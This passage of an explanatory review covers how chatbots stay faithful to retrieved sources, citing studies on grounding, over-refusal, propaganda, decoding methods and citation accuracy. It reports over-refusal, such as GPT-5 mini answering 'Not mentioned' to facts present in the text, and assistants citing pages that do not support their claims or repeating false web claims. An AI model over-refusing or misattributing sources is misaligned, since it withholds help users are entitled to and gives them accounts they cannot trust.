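Ghaddar and colleagues then tested models that had not trained on FaithDial, giving them three examples and instructions to use only the snippet. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, and GPT-3.5, the ChatGPT model of the time, were both much more capable than the fine-tuned models. They also tested Llama-2-7B twice, once with the prompt and once after training on FaithDial. The table shows results on the hard version.

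| Type of reply | Llama-2, trained on FaithDial | Llama-2, prompted | Mixtral, prompted | ChatGPT, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 27% | 13% | 64% | 56% |
| Answers the user but adds unsupported material | 0% | 37% | 14% | 13% |
| Repeats the whole snippet or the irrelevant part | 54% | 9% | 9% | 7% |
| Says it doesn't know, but repeats some or all of the snippet | 13% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
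| Combines the two facts wrongly | 5% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Other, including severe hallucination | 1% | 32% | 4% | 12% |

Mixtral and ChatGPT answered correctly about five times as often as FLAN-T5 and GODEL, but they went beyond the snippet in at least 13–14% of replies, even though they were told not to. Model size probably explains most of the difference in correct answers. Comparing the two Llama-2 columns is fairer because the model is the same.

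Ghaddar and colleagues conclude that training on FaithDial made models lose the ability to take account of the conversation. Llama-2's results only partly support this. After training, it gave twice as many correct replies, and its severe hallucinations almost disappeared. But if replies that answer the user and then add something unsupported also count as responsive, 50% of the prompted version's replies were responsive, compared with 27% of the trained version's. Fewer hallucinations may justify this loss of responsiveness in a medical chatbot, but someone chatting about bakeries would probably prefer the answer with an extra remark.

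### Why FaithDial's raters were satisfied

Dziri and colleagues had people judge FaithDial's models, and the judges noticed no such loss. They rated each faithful reply from 1 to 4 for cooperativeness, which included whether it fitted the previous turn, and for engagingness, which was whether it moved the conversation forward. All the models in this table are versions of T5.

| Training data and method | Hallucinated | Cooperativeness | Engagingness |
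|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia, standard | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.72 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, CTRL | 44.2% | 1.97 | 1.33 |
| FaithDial, standard | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.33 |
| FaithDial, CTRL | 20.8% | 2.55 | 2.10 |
| FaithDial, contrastive loss | 19.9% | 3.79 | 2.60 |

Making a chatbot more faithful need not make it less pleasant to talk to, and how much it loses depends on the data and the method. CTRL lowered cooperativeness by about a point on each dataset. The model trained with the contrastive loss was just as faithful as CTRL and scored highest on both qualities. The edited data alone improved both faithfulness and cooperativeness.

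These ratings are compatible with CHARP's results, because the raters saw ordinary FaithDial conversations, where paraphrasing the snippet is usually reasonable. The advantage shrank on other kinds of conversation. On Topical-Chat, the FaithDial model scored 3.07 for cooperativeness, against 3.53 for a model trained on Topical-Chat, and its engagingness was also lower. On CMU-DoG, its cooperativeness was slightly lower (3.29 against 3.43) but its engagingness was higher (2.14 against 1.57), although Dziri and colleagues write that both fell.

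### Told not to make things up

Developers of current assistants more often use an instruction than special training to hold a model to its source. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) measured what models lose under such an instruction. They inserted invented facts about fictional characters into long texts made from Balzac's novels, so that models couldn't answer from what they had learned in training. Each quiz had 30 questions. Some asked for a stated fact, some required an inference, and others tested whether the model would invent something the text didn't contain.

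One prompt instructed the model to give the most logical answer it could clearly infer from the text. The other added an instruction to answer "Not mentioned" if the text neither stated nor implied the information, and ended with "Don't make it up." The table shows scores without and with this addition, on texts that filled each model's maximum input.

| Model | Stated facts | Inferences | Faithfulness |
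|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 89% → 72% | 88% → 68% | 73% → 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99% → 97% | 92% → 94% | 84% → 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% → 97% | 98% → 99% | 86% → 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% → 67% | 48% → 48% | 78% → 77% |

GPT-5 mini invented less, but it also began to answer "Not mentioned" when the fact was in the text. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this loss a "Safety Tax". Only one of their four models clearly showed it, though they present it as a general danger. DeepSeek became somewhat more faithful with almost no loss, and the instruction hardly affected the other two. Even GPT-5 mini lost an average of only 6 points on stated facts across all text lengths, so the problem occurs mostly with very long inputs.

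Some of the gain in faithfulness may come from offering "Not mentioned" as an answer, which the first prompt didn't do, rather than from the warning. A prompt that offered this answer without the warning might have achieved much the same gain, but the study didn't include one.

A faithfulness score can't reveal this kind of failure, because a model that refuses every question invents nothing and scores 100%. GPT-5 mini came close to refusing every question when the facts were clustered in the middle of the text. With the stricter prompt, its score for stated facts fell from 60% to 0%, while its faithfulness rose from 80% to 100%. These figures come from one quiz per prompt, so they show that this can happen, but not how often.

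*RefusalBench* (2025) deals with this by altering sources and questions to different degrees. If a passage is changed to say that a company paid "an undisclosed sum", a model asked for the price should decline to answer. Milder changes leave the question answerable, so a refusal counts as a mistake.

Developers can also make a chatbot too willing to answer. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that answers from medical documents. Its developers found that the model deflected too many questions, so they changed the prompt. With Google's Gemma 4, faithfulness failures caused by refusals fell from 27 to 7, but those caused by additions the documents didn't support rose from 28 to 55.

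### Scoring faithfulness and helpfulness together

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a reply as accurate only if it both stays within a supplied document and addresses the user's request. In one example, the document is a company's financial report, and a user asks for the main reasons revenue fell in the third quarter. The model replies that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document supports this reply, but the reply gives none of the reasons the user asked for.

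Disqualifying unhelpful replies lowered models' scores by 1–5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The true share of unhelpful replies is probably higher than the share disqualified, because a reply was disqualified only if all three language models acting as judges agreed that it was inadequate.

Models of late 2025 still score well short of perfect on the benchmark. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, ran it again with newer judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 74.2%, ahead of GPT-5 at 69.6% and the newer Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%. A single unsupported claim can fail a long reply, so these scores don't mean that a quarter of what the models wrote was invented. They also don't separate failures from adding material from failures from evading the request.

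Another test on the leaderboard does separate wrong answers from missing ones. It gives every model the same search tool and asks difficult questions with short answers. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two columns.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 4.4% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 9.1% | 13.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.2% | 16.9% | 9.9% |
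| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.8% | 22.2% | 8.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the fewest wrong answers of the four models, but also the fewest correct ones. Per 100 questions, it gave about 4 fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro and 14 fewer correct ones. Caution explains only part of this difference, since the models also differ in how well they search. Whether Sonnet's behaviour is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

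These tests use single requests, so they can't detect the failure that CHARP exposed. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 110 conversations, of about eight turns each, between people and a system that searched documents. Its reference replies have to be faithful, appropriate to the question, natural and complete. Annotators had to correct the draft reply on 92% of turns, although Mixtral, which wrote the drafts, was no longer among the best models.

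In a conversation, ignoring what the user said earlier also harms the search. After asking who runs Apple, for example, a user may type "its address?", which matches nothing useful. With the best search method that Katsis and colleagues tested, the top five results contained 89% of the relevant passages for opening questions but 47% for later ones. Adding the whole conversation to the query made the search worse, because it kept returning the same passages. Having a language model rewrite the message as a full question, such as "What is the address of Apple Inc?", helped a little.

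The follow-up benchmark *MTRAG-UN* (2026) has 666 tasks that focus on the hardest cases. Models still struggled with questions that depend on earlier turns, are too vague to answer without clarification, or can't be answered from the documents.

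## What happens when the source is missing, wrong or contradicts the model's memory?

A chatbot that sticks to its source depends on what the search returns. Suppose a user asks which famous laboratory had the "room 404" that gave the web's "Page Not Found" error its number. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) compares two passages a search might return. One says the room was at CERN, the European physics laboratory. The other explains that a 404 error can result from a mistyped address or a deleted page. Both are on topic, but only the first answers the question.

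### Relevant text without the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from it. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. A text that says only that Ali lives in Paris isn't sufficient to tell which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about him taking the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

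A system can judge whether a text is sufficient to answer a question before it writes a reply, but it can judge faithfulness only afterwards. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge sufficiency by breaking the question into smaller ones, trying to answer each from the text, and then outputting 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. In the prompt's example, the question is when the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The text says that the publisher was the British Railways Board, which operated from 1963 to 2001, so the label is 1. Gemini's labels matched people's on 93% of 115 test cases. Checking whether the text contains the right answer matched on 81%, but a live chatbot can't use that check because it requires having the right answer already.

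Source text often doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. Gemini classified the text as insufficient for 55.4% of sampled questions from Musique, even though the dataset supplies passages for its questions, which require combining two to four facts. The figure was 22.6% for FreshQA, where people had chosen the web pages.

The next table shows how five models answered the 115 cases that people had labelled.

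| Model | Wrong, sufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text | Declined, insufficient text | Correct, insufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |

Claude almost never answered wrongly when the text was sufficient, but it gave wrong answers to more than a third of the questions when the text was insufficient. Only 52 questions had insufficient text, so the ranking of the models is rough. All five models declined to answer more often than they answered wrongly. On the larger question sets, Joren and colleagues found that models tended to answer wrongly more often than they declined, especially when a question required several facts, so how often models guess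 depends a lot on the questions.

### Does unhelpful text make models guess?

Models decline to answer less often when they are given retrieved text. Without it, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question and Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1%. With it, they declined 18.6% and 52%. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed (34.4% to 31.2%). Retrieval is partly meant to reduce refusals, since some of the text contains the answer, but it does harm if wrong answers increase as well.

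Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers 10.2% of the time without any text and 66.1% of the time with insufficient text. The first figure appears to cover all the questions and the second only those with insufficient text, which may be harder, so the text probably didn't cause the whole increase. Mistral 7B, a small model that guessed at most questions anyway, gave slightly fewer wrong answers on Musique with retrieved text than without it (59.4% against 63.6%). The risk that added text will lead to wrong answers therefore seems greatest for models that would otherwise have declined to answer.

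Making the chatbot decline whenever the text is insufficient would discard many good answers. Depending on the model and question set, 35–62% of answers given with insufficient text were correct. Sometimes the answer was already in the model's memory, sometimes the question had only two possible answers, and sometimes the text supplied the one fact the model was missing. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence estimate to predict which answers were wrong. Withholding those answers raised accuracy on the remaining questions by up to 10%.

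Training Mistral to say "I don't know" was less successful. The team changed the answer to "I don't know" in a fifth of the training examples, choosing ones whose text was insufficient to answer the question. The trained model declined to answer only 2.2% of Musique questions, compared with 11.8% before training. The other four fifths of the examples all had an answer, which probably taught the model to always give one.

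Another option is to search again. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product in which one model reads the retrieved passages and a draft answer, lists what is missing and requests another search. If a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions, and the first search finds nothing on allergies, the system searches the records for "rashes". The system answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly while choosing among four document collections. Google reports accuracy up to 34% higher than with a standard system, but the product also plans and rewrites its searches, so checking for missing information may account for only part of the gain.

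### Questions the source answers in part

A source often covers only part of what a user asks. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, wrote questions with three parts and supplied text that answered one, two or all of them. In one, a user asks whether migrants to the UK must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether it covers their family. The text says that they must pay and that family members have the same entitlement, but it doesn't say whether healthcare is then free. A chatbot might assume that it is free for all of them.

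Without instructions on how to use the text, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the text didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. When Mohammadi added a sentence telling the models to answer only from the text and to say when it didn't cover something, the rates fell to 0% for Claude and 6% for Llama, though Llama also left 7% of the covered parts unanswered.

The remaining errors were mostly overstatements. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" in an English test became "the score needed is 6.5", which could put off an applicant whom some programmes would accept. Claude Haiku, acting as the judge, found an added or strengthened claim in only 2% of Haiku's covered answers and 8% of Llama's. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger judge, found such claims in 17% and 19%. The study has only five scenarios, all written by one author, but the instruction's effect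 is too large for that to explain.

Models do much worse when they also have to explain what is wrong with the source. *RefusalBench* counts a refusal as correct only if the model gives the right reason, such as missing information or a contradiction, so its scores understate how often models avoid a bad answer. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest with one document, at 73.0%. With several documents it scored only 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 47.4%. With one document, GPT-4o failed to decline only 4.3% of the time when it should have, but it often gave the wrong reason.

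Models sometimes answer even when they detect that information is missing. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) tested reasoning models on questions that left out a necessary detail. Qwen3-Thinking detected the problem in 77.8% of cases but declined to answer in only 63.6%.

### A source that used to be right

A text can be sufficient and still be false. Robert Cailliau, who helped to develop the web at CERN, has called the story about room 404 a myth. The passage that tells this story would still pass a check for sufficiency, and a faithful chatbot would repeat it.

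Other sources are correct at first but go out of date. In a sample conversation that Shuster and colleagues published in 2021, a user names the footballer Thierry Henry as a favourite player. The chatbot FiD-RAG, which had searched a stored copy of Wikipedia, replies that he is the current manager of the French club Monaco. This matched the stored copy and was true when the copy was made, but Monaco dismissed him in January 2019. Without retrieval, the model BART wrongly replies that Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams, so the old copy of Wikipedia was still far better than none.

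An updated copy of Wikipedia would correct this error. Another chatbot in the study avoided the problem by calling Henry a "football coach and former player", which doesn't go out of date so quickly.

### False pages on the live web

Searching the live web keeps the source current but also exposes the chatbot to false pages. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims spreading online. In August 2025 it asked them whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". According to The Decoder, that claim came from a Russian influence operation.

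NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, which quotes the audit. The table also includes the July audit of 11 chatbots, from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). For the two August audits, the last column is 100% minus the other two.

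| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Declined | Corrected the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The headline "nearly doubles" is accurate, but the chatbots also corrected more claims (65%, up from 51%) because they answered questions they would previously have declined. Among the questions they answered, the share of false replies rose from 26% (18/69) to 35%, which is worse but much less than a doubling.

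The July result is another reason for caution, because a rise from 20% to 35% in one month probably reflects the choice of claims more than any change in the chatbots. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of just over 28% for January 2026, based on ten claims. These audits are good evidence that assistants often repeat false claims, but weak evidence of a trend.

In August 2025, Claude repeated false claims 10% of the time and Gemini about 17%. Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, had corrected every claim a year earlier but now repeated almost half. The audits don't show whether each false reply came from a web page or from the model's memory. For breaking news, web pages are the more likely source, because the events happened after training. NewsGuard (2025) found in its June audit that false claims often spread before any accurate reporting existed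 for a chatbot to find.

Chatbots can still give misinformation after a correct page exists. The British fact-checking organization Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims before and after publishing its own articles on those claims, and received misinformation both times.

In a more encouraging test in August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the example of a question that asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv. Russia had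 actually shelled the monastery, and every chatbot caught the false premise.

The standard was fairly lenient. NPR counted a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the false story at all. A search engine failed only if all the relevant links on its first page gave false information. The two kinds of failure aren't really comparable, since a reader of search results still has to choose which link to believe.

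Telling a model to decline when it lacks good evidence gives little protection against a false page. A page with one wrong name looks like any other page that answers the question. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested such an instruction by replacing the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and mixing the passage with four others that contained no answer. The instruction worked well for small models when the evidence was missing, but not when a passage was misleading.

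### When the text contradicts a correct memory

A model may still be able to reject a false page if it remembers the right answer. In *ClashEval* (2024), an early test of this, Wu, Wu and Zou altered the answers in documents on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. When the models had known the right answer, they still adopted the false one more than 60% of the time. They were more likely to keep their own answer if they had been confident of it, or if the altered one was far from the truth.

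*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares false text with true text about something else. Suppose the question is what California's minimum wage was on 1 January 2015, when it was $9. A false text might give the wage on that date as $10, while an off-target text might correctly give it as $10 on 1 January 2016. A chatbot that uses an out-of-date page makes the same kind of mistake as one that accepts the off-target text, because both apply a fact to the wrong date.

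The team wrote 959 multiple-choice questions of this kind about dates, places and people or things that share a name, and tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on them. The table shows how often the text made a model switch to the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any text.

| Text supplied | Switched to the text's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Off-target text alone | 29.3% |
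| Off-target text with correct text | 0.9% |
| False text alone | 75.4% |
| Correct text, then false text | 3.9% |
| False text, then correct text | 38.1% |

A false statement about the exact subject of the question usually overrode the model's memorized answer. Text that wasn't about that subject did so much less often, in 29.3% of cases on average, and rarely when the correct text was also present. OLMo-2 accounts for much of the 29.3% because it switched answers in 72.8% of cases, compared with 16–26% for the other five models.

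Some of the "known" answers were probably lucky guesses. To screen these out, Wang and colleagues took a subset of the questions and kept only those that a model answered correctly in all three of the orders in which the options were shown. On these questions, false text misled the models 57.9% of the time and off-target text 17.6%. These figures are better estimates of how often text overrides real knowledge.

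Order matters for search because these models are about ten times as likely to follow a false page when it ranks above a correct one as when it ranks below. However, every text came after the question, so the first may have had more influence just because it was closer to the question. The models also answered without reasoning first, and larger models may compare the two texts more carefully.

Wang and colleagues then told the models to use only text that applied to the question, not to correct it from memory, and to decline if no text applied or the texts conflicted. With off-target text alone, wrong switches fell from 29.3% to 15.1%, but correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0% because the models now declined instead of using what they knew. With false text alone, they still gave the text's answer 69.4% of the time, as instructed. Even with only correct text, accuracy fell from 98.7% to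 91.3%, a loss similar to the over-refusal that other strict instructions cause.

### Context-aware decoding

Sometimes the text is right and the model's memory is out of date, and the developer wants the text to win. Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues described in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2024), does this by changing how the model picks each word. It runs the model once with the source and once without, and favours words that the source makes more likely:

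new p(word) ∝ p(word | source, question) × [ p(word | source, question) / p(word | question) ]^α

The symbol ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. Both runs also take the reply written so far as input. If α is 0, nothing changes, and a larger α gives the source more influence. Yu and colleagues' method for ignoring distracting details also compares two runs but adjusts the results in nearly the opposite direction.

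Suppose a user asks where the most recent Summer Olympics took place. The source correctly gives Paris, but the model learned "Tokyo" in training. The probabilities in this example are invented, and α is 1.

| | Paris | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| With the source | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Without the source | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Before scaling | 0.4 × 0.4/0.1 = 1.6 | 0.6 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.4 |
| After scaling | 0.8 | 0.2 |

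Ordinary decoding would most likely answer "Tokyo". The source has made "Paris" four times as likely as it was, so context-aware decoding raises its probability to 80% and the model gives the right answer.

Now suppose the user asks where the 2020 Summer Olympics took place, and the search finds a page that wrongly says Paris. If the model produces the same probabilities, context-aware decoding again raises "Paris" to 80%, but this time it turns a right answer into a wrong one. The formula measures how much the source changes the model's prediction, not whether the source is true.

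When the source and the model's memory agree, the correction is less useful and can distort a good answer. A later version, AdaCAD, therefore makes the correction stronger the more the two runs differ.

### A bonus for words in the source

Context-Fidelity Boosting, which Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026, adds a bonus to the score of every word that appears in the source, before the model turns its scores into probabilities:

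new score = old score + Δ, if the word is in the source

In the simplest version, Δ is fixed. Another version makes it depend on D, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the source changes the model's predictions:

Δ = δ_min + (δ_max − δ_min) × D

A third version, called token-aware, gives more of the bonus to words that the model is attending to or that are close in meaning to the rest of the source.

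Adding Δ to a word's score multiplies its probability by e^Δ, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. In the first Olympics example, a bonus of 1 raises "Paris" from 0.4 to 1.09 and leaves "Tokyo" at 0.6, so "Paris" has a 64% probability after rescaling. But if the source also mentions Tokyo as the previous host, both words get the bonus and "Tokyo" stays ahead. Context-aware decoding would still favour "Paris" if the probabilities were the same, because it compares each word's probability with the one the model gives it without the source.

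Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on two sets of questions. In NQ-Synth, the text agrees with the model's memory. In NQ-Swap, someone has replaced the right answer in the text with a wrong one, and the model scores a point for giving the replacement.

| Method | NQ-Synth, Mistral 7B | NQ-Synth, Llama 3 8B | NQ-Swap, Mistral 7B | NQ-Swap, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | 48.2% | 66.8% | 50.1% | 58.5% |
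| AdaCAD | 48.3% | 48.4% | 73.8% | 86.5% |
| Context-Fidelity Boosting, token-aware | 60.1% | 73.4% | 35.7% | 32.4% |

The new method did best when the text and the model's memory agreed, and worst of the three when they conflicted. The comparison leaves out ordinary decoding, so we can't tell how much any of the methods helped on these questions. All of them need the model's score for every possible word, which developers have but users of commercial chatbots usually don't.

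"Accuracy" on NQ-Swap measures how often a model repeats a false text, which Llama 3 did 86.5% of the time with AdaCAD. Following the text would be useful if it were a new edition of an encyclopedia and the model's memory were out of date. But if a search had ranked a propaganda page first, the method with the highest score would do the most harm.

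## Do the citations in AI assistants support what the assistants say?

A user who suspects that a chatbot has relied on a false page or ignored a true one can open the links beside its answer. Assistants that search the web usually link to pages that exist, but field studies in news, law and medicine have found that these pages often don't support the statements they are cited for. Most of the assistants tested are now at least a year old.

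### How a citation gets attached

In the simplest design, the system numbers the passages it has retrieved, puts them in the model's input and tells the model to cite them by number. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (Pandya, 2026) gives the example of a reply that cites one passage for the year the Eiffel Tower was completed and another for its designer's name. The interface can then turn each number into a link. The model predicts these numbers the same way it predicts words, so it can cite a passage that doesn't contain the claim, just as it can write a wrong date.

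Some systems write a sentence first and then look for a page that matches it. A model without a search tool has to produce the whole reference from memory, including the title and web address.

The table shows four ways a citation can fail. The first three examples come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of assistants' news answers conducted by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The fourth example is invented.

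| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The page does not exist | Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all gave the Norwegian broadcaster NRK credible-looking links to pages that didn't exist |
| The page exists but does not contain the claim | Perplexity wrote that the German news programme *Tagesschau* calls Viktor Orbán's rule authoritarian and illiberal, which the cited page doesn't do |
| The page contains only part of the claim | ChatGPT gave detailed figures on China's exports, many of which were in neither of its two sources |
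| The system found the page after writing the sentence | A model gives Roald Dahl's birthplace from memory, and a search then finds a page that agrees |

A page found after the sentence was written may support it, and the user can check the claim against that page. But the page doesn't show where the claim came from. A search may also find pages that match a false statement, such as those that repeat the myth about room 404 at CERN.

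### Citation precision and citation recall

Researchers usually score citations with two measures. Citation recall is the share of claims that have full support from their own links, and citation precision is the share of links that support the claim they are attached to:

citation recall = fully supported claims / all claims that need a source

citation precision = supporting links / all links

Suppose a chatbot makes three claims about Roald Dahl's books and life, and gives three links.

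| Claim | Links | What the linked pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| Dahl was born in Cardiff | 2 | Both give Cardiff as his birthplace |
| He published *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* in 1964 | 1 | The page names him as the author but gives no date |
| Quentin Blake illustrated *The BFG* | 0 | |

Only the claim about Cardiff has full support, so recall is 1/3, or 33%. Two of the three links support their claim, so precision is 2/3, or 67%. Some studies combine the two into a citation F1, which here is 2 × (1/3 × 2/3) / (1/3 + 2/3) = 0.44. All three claims are true, but the scores are below 100% because they measure whether a reader can confirm the reply from its links, not whether it is correct.

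Recall and precision depend heavily on whether partial support counts. If the page without a date counted as support, recall would rise to 67% and precision to 100%.

A developer can also improve one measure without making the reply more useful. Removing the link to the page without a date would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 33%. Adding links tends to raise recall but lower precision. When NRK asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, Perplexity listed 19 web addresses and referred to three in its answer. If all 19 counted as citations, precision would be at most 16%.

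### News answers

For the EBU and BBC study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants the same 30 questions in May and June 2025. ChatGPT was using GPT-4o, and Gemini was using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions came from real searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

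The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. The percentages in the table's last column come from the study's published counts and exclude misquotations, which the journalists rated separately.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem | Significant factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
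| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the most sourcing problems but the fewest serious factual errors. An assistant can therefore be about as accurate as its rivals while its answers are much harder for users to check. Gemini linked to no specific page in 42% of its answers. It also often credited a broadcaster without linking to it. In one answer to a question from the US broadcaster NPR, Gemini claimed to draw on NPR's reporting, but none of the 11 sources it listed were from NPR.

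The 31% is an average over four very different assistants, and would be 18% without Gemini. It is also a share of answers rather than citations, and includes answers without links, so it doesn't estimate how often a given link fails to support its claim.

The wording of the questions may have inflated Gemini's rate. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few ordinary users would add. The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have responded by mentioning the broadcaster without using its articles. The journalists also worked for the organizations whose content the assistants were asked to use, but the blind ratings and a second check of every significant problem make serious bias less likely.

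Some answers misused a source in ways that a link checker would not detect. When Perplexity found nothing on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute, it concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one. It also presented a satirical Radio France column about Tesla owners as fact.

Assistants had improved since the BBC's first study, published in February 2025. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The October 2025 study doesn't seem to have been repeated in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures in July, so there seems to be no comparable measurement of the models people use now.

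### Real cases that don't support the claim

Courts have sanctioned some lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT invented. LexisNexis has advertised its research assistant, Lexis+ AI, as providing "linked hallucination-free legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested Lexis+ AI and two products from LexisNexis's main competitor, Thomson Reuters. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions, registered them publicly before the test and reviewed every answer by hand.

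An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. A correct answer with no citation counted as incomplete, because it made no false claim about a source.

LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports tests of legal research tools, which it dates to May 2024. Lexis+ AI gave accurate, properly supported answers to 65% of the questions and hallucinated on 17%. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and with proper support, and hallucinated on 33%. The company's other product, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. GPT-4, working without search, hallucinated on 43%.

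Searching a legal database therefore helped mainly with the problem of invented cases. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it linked to a real 2010 case in which another judge wrote the opinion. In another answer, Lexis+ AI stated that courts still apply the "undue burden" standard to abortion laws, although the Supreme Court overruled that standard in 2022. It cited a real case that no court had overturned, but that case described the old standard.

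These citations are free of hallucination by LexisNexis's apparent definition, because the documents exist. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that answered every question by citing *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 school segregation case, would also meet this definition. They argue that a real but irrelevant case can be more dangerous than an invented one. This is convincing, because a lawyer can expose an invented case by looking up its title, but has to read a real one to find that it doesn't support the claim.

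The rates probably overstate how often lawyers encountered these errors in ordinary work. Many of the questions tested known weaknesses, such as areas where the law had changed or differed between courts, and 22 contained a false premise. One was a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with stealing sunlight from solar panels. The team also counted a citation as a hallucination when it came from the wrong jurisdiction, even if the tool described it accurately. The products have changed since 2024, so their ranking may no longer hold.

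The gap between real sources and supporting sources has lasted longer, and the late-2025 models still showed it on HalluHard's research questions.

### Medical references

*Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence, a search-based tool for clinicians, gave in response to 150 prompts. The study confirmed none as fabricated. This is good evidence that such a tool can avoid invented references, but the study didn't test whether the references supported OpenEvidence's claims. That would take a lot of work, because the answers averaged about 33 references each.

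*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a system that checks chatbots' citations automatically. It generates medical questions, has a chatbot answer them with sources, splits each answer into single statements and uses a language model to judge whether the sources support each one. An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), covered 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4, the judge, agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time.

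Depending on the model, about 50–90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. The highest rates came from models that had to recall references from memory. For GPT-4 with search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement.

Judging by the two figures for GPT-4, unsupported statements tend to occur in the same answers. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, only 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported, but slightly more than half of GPT-4's answers were. A user who finds one unsupported statement therefore has reason to distrust the rest of that answer.

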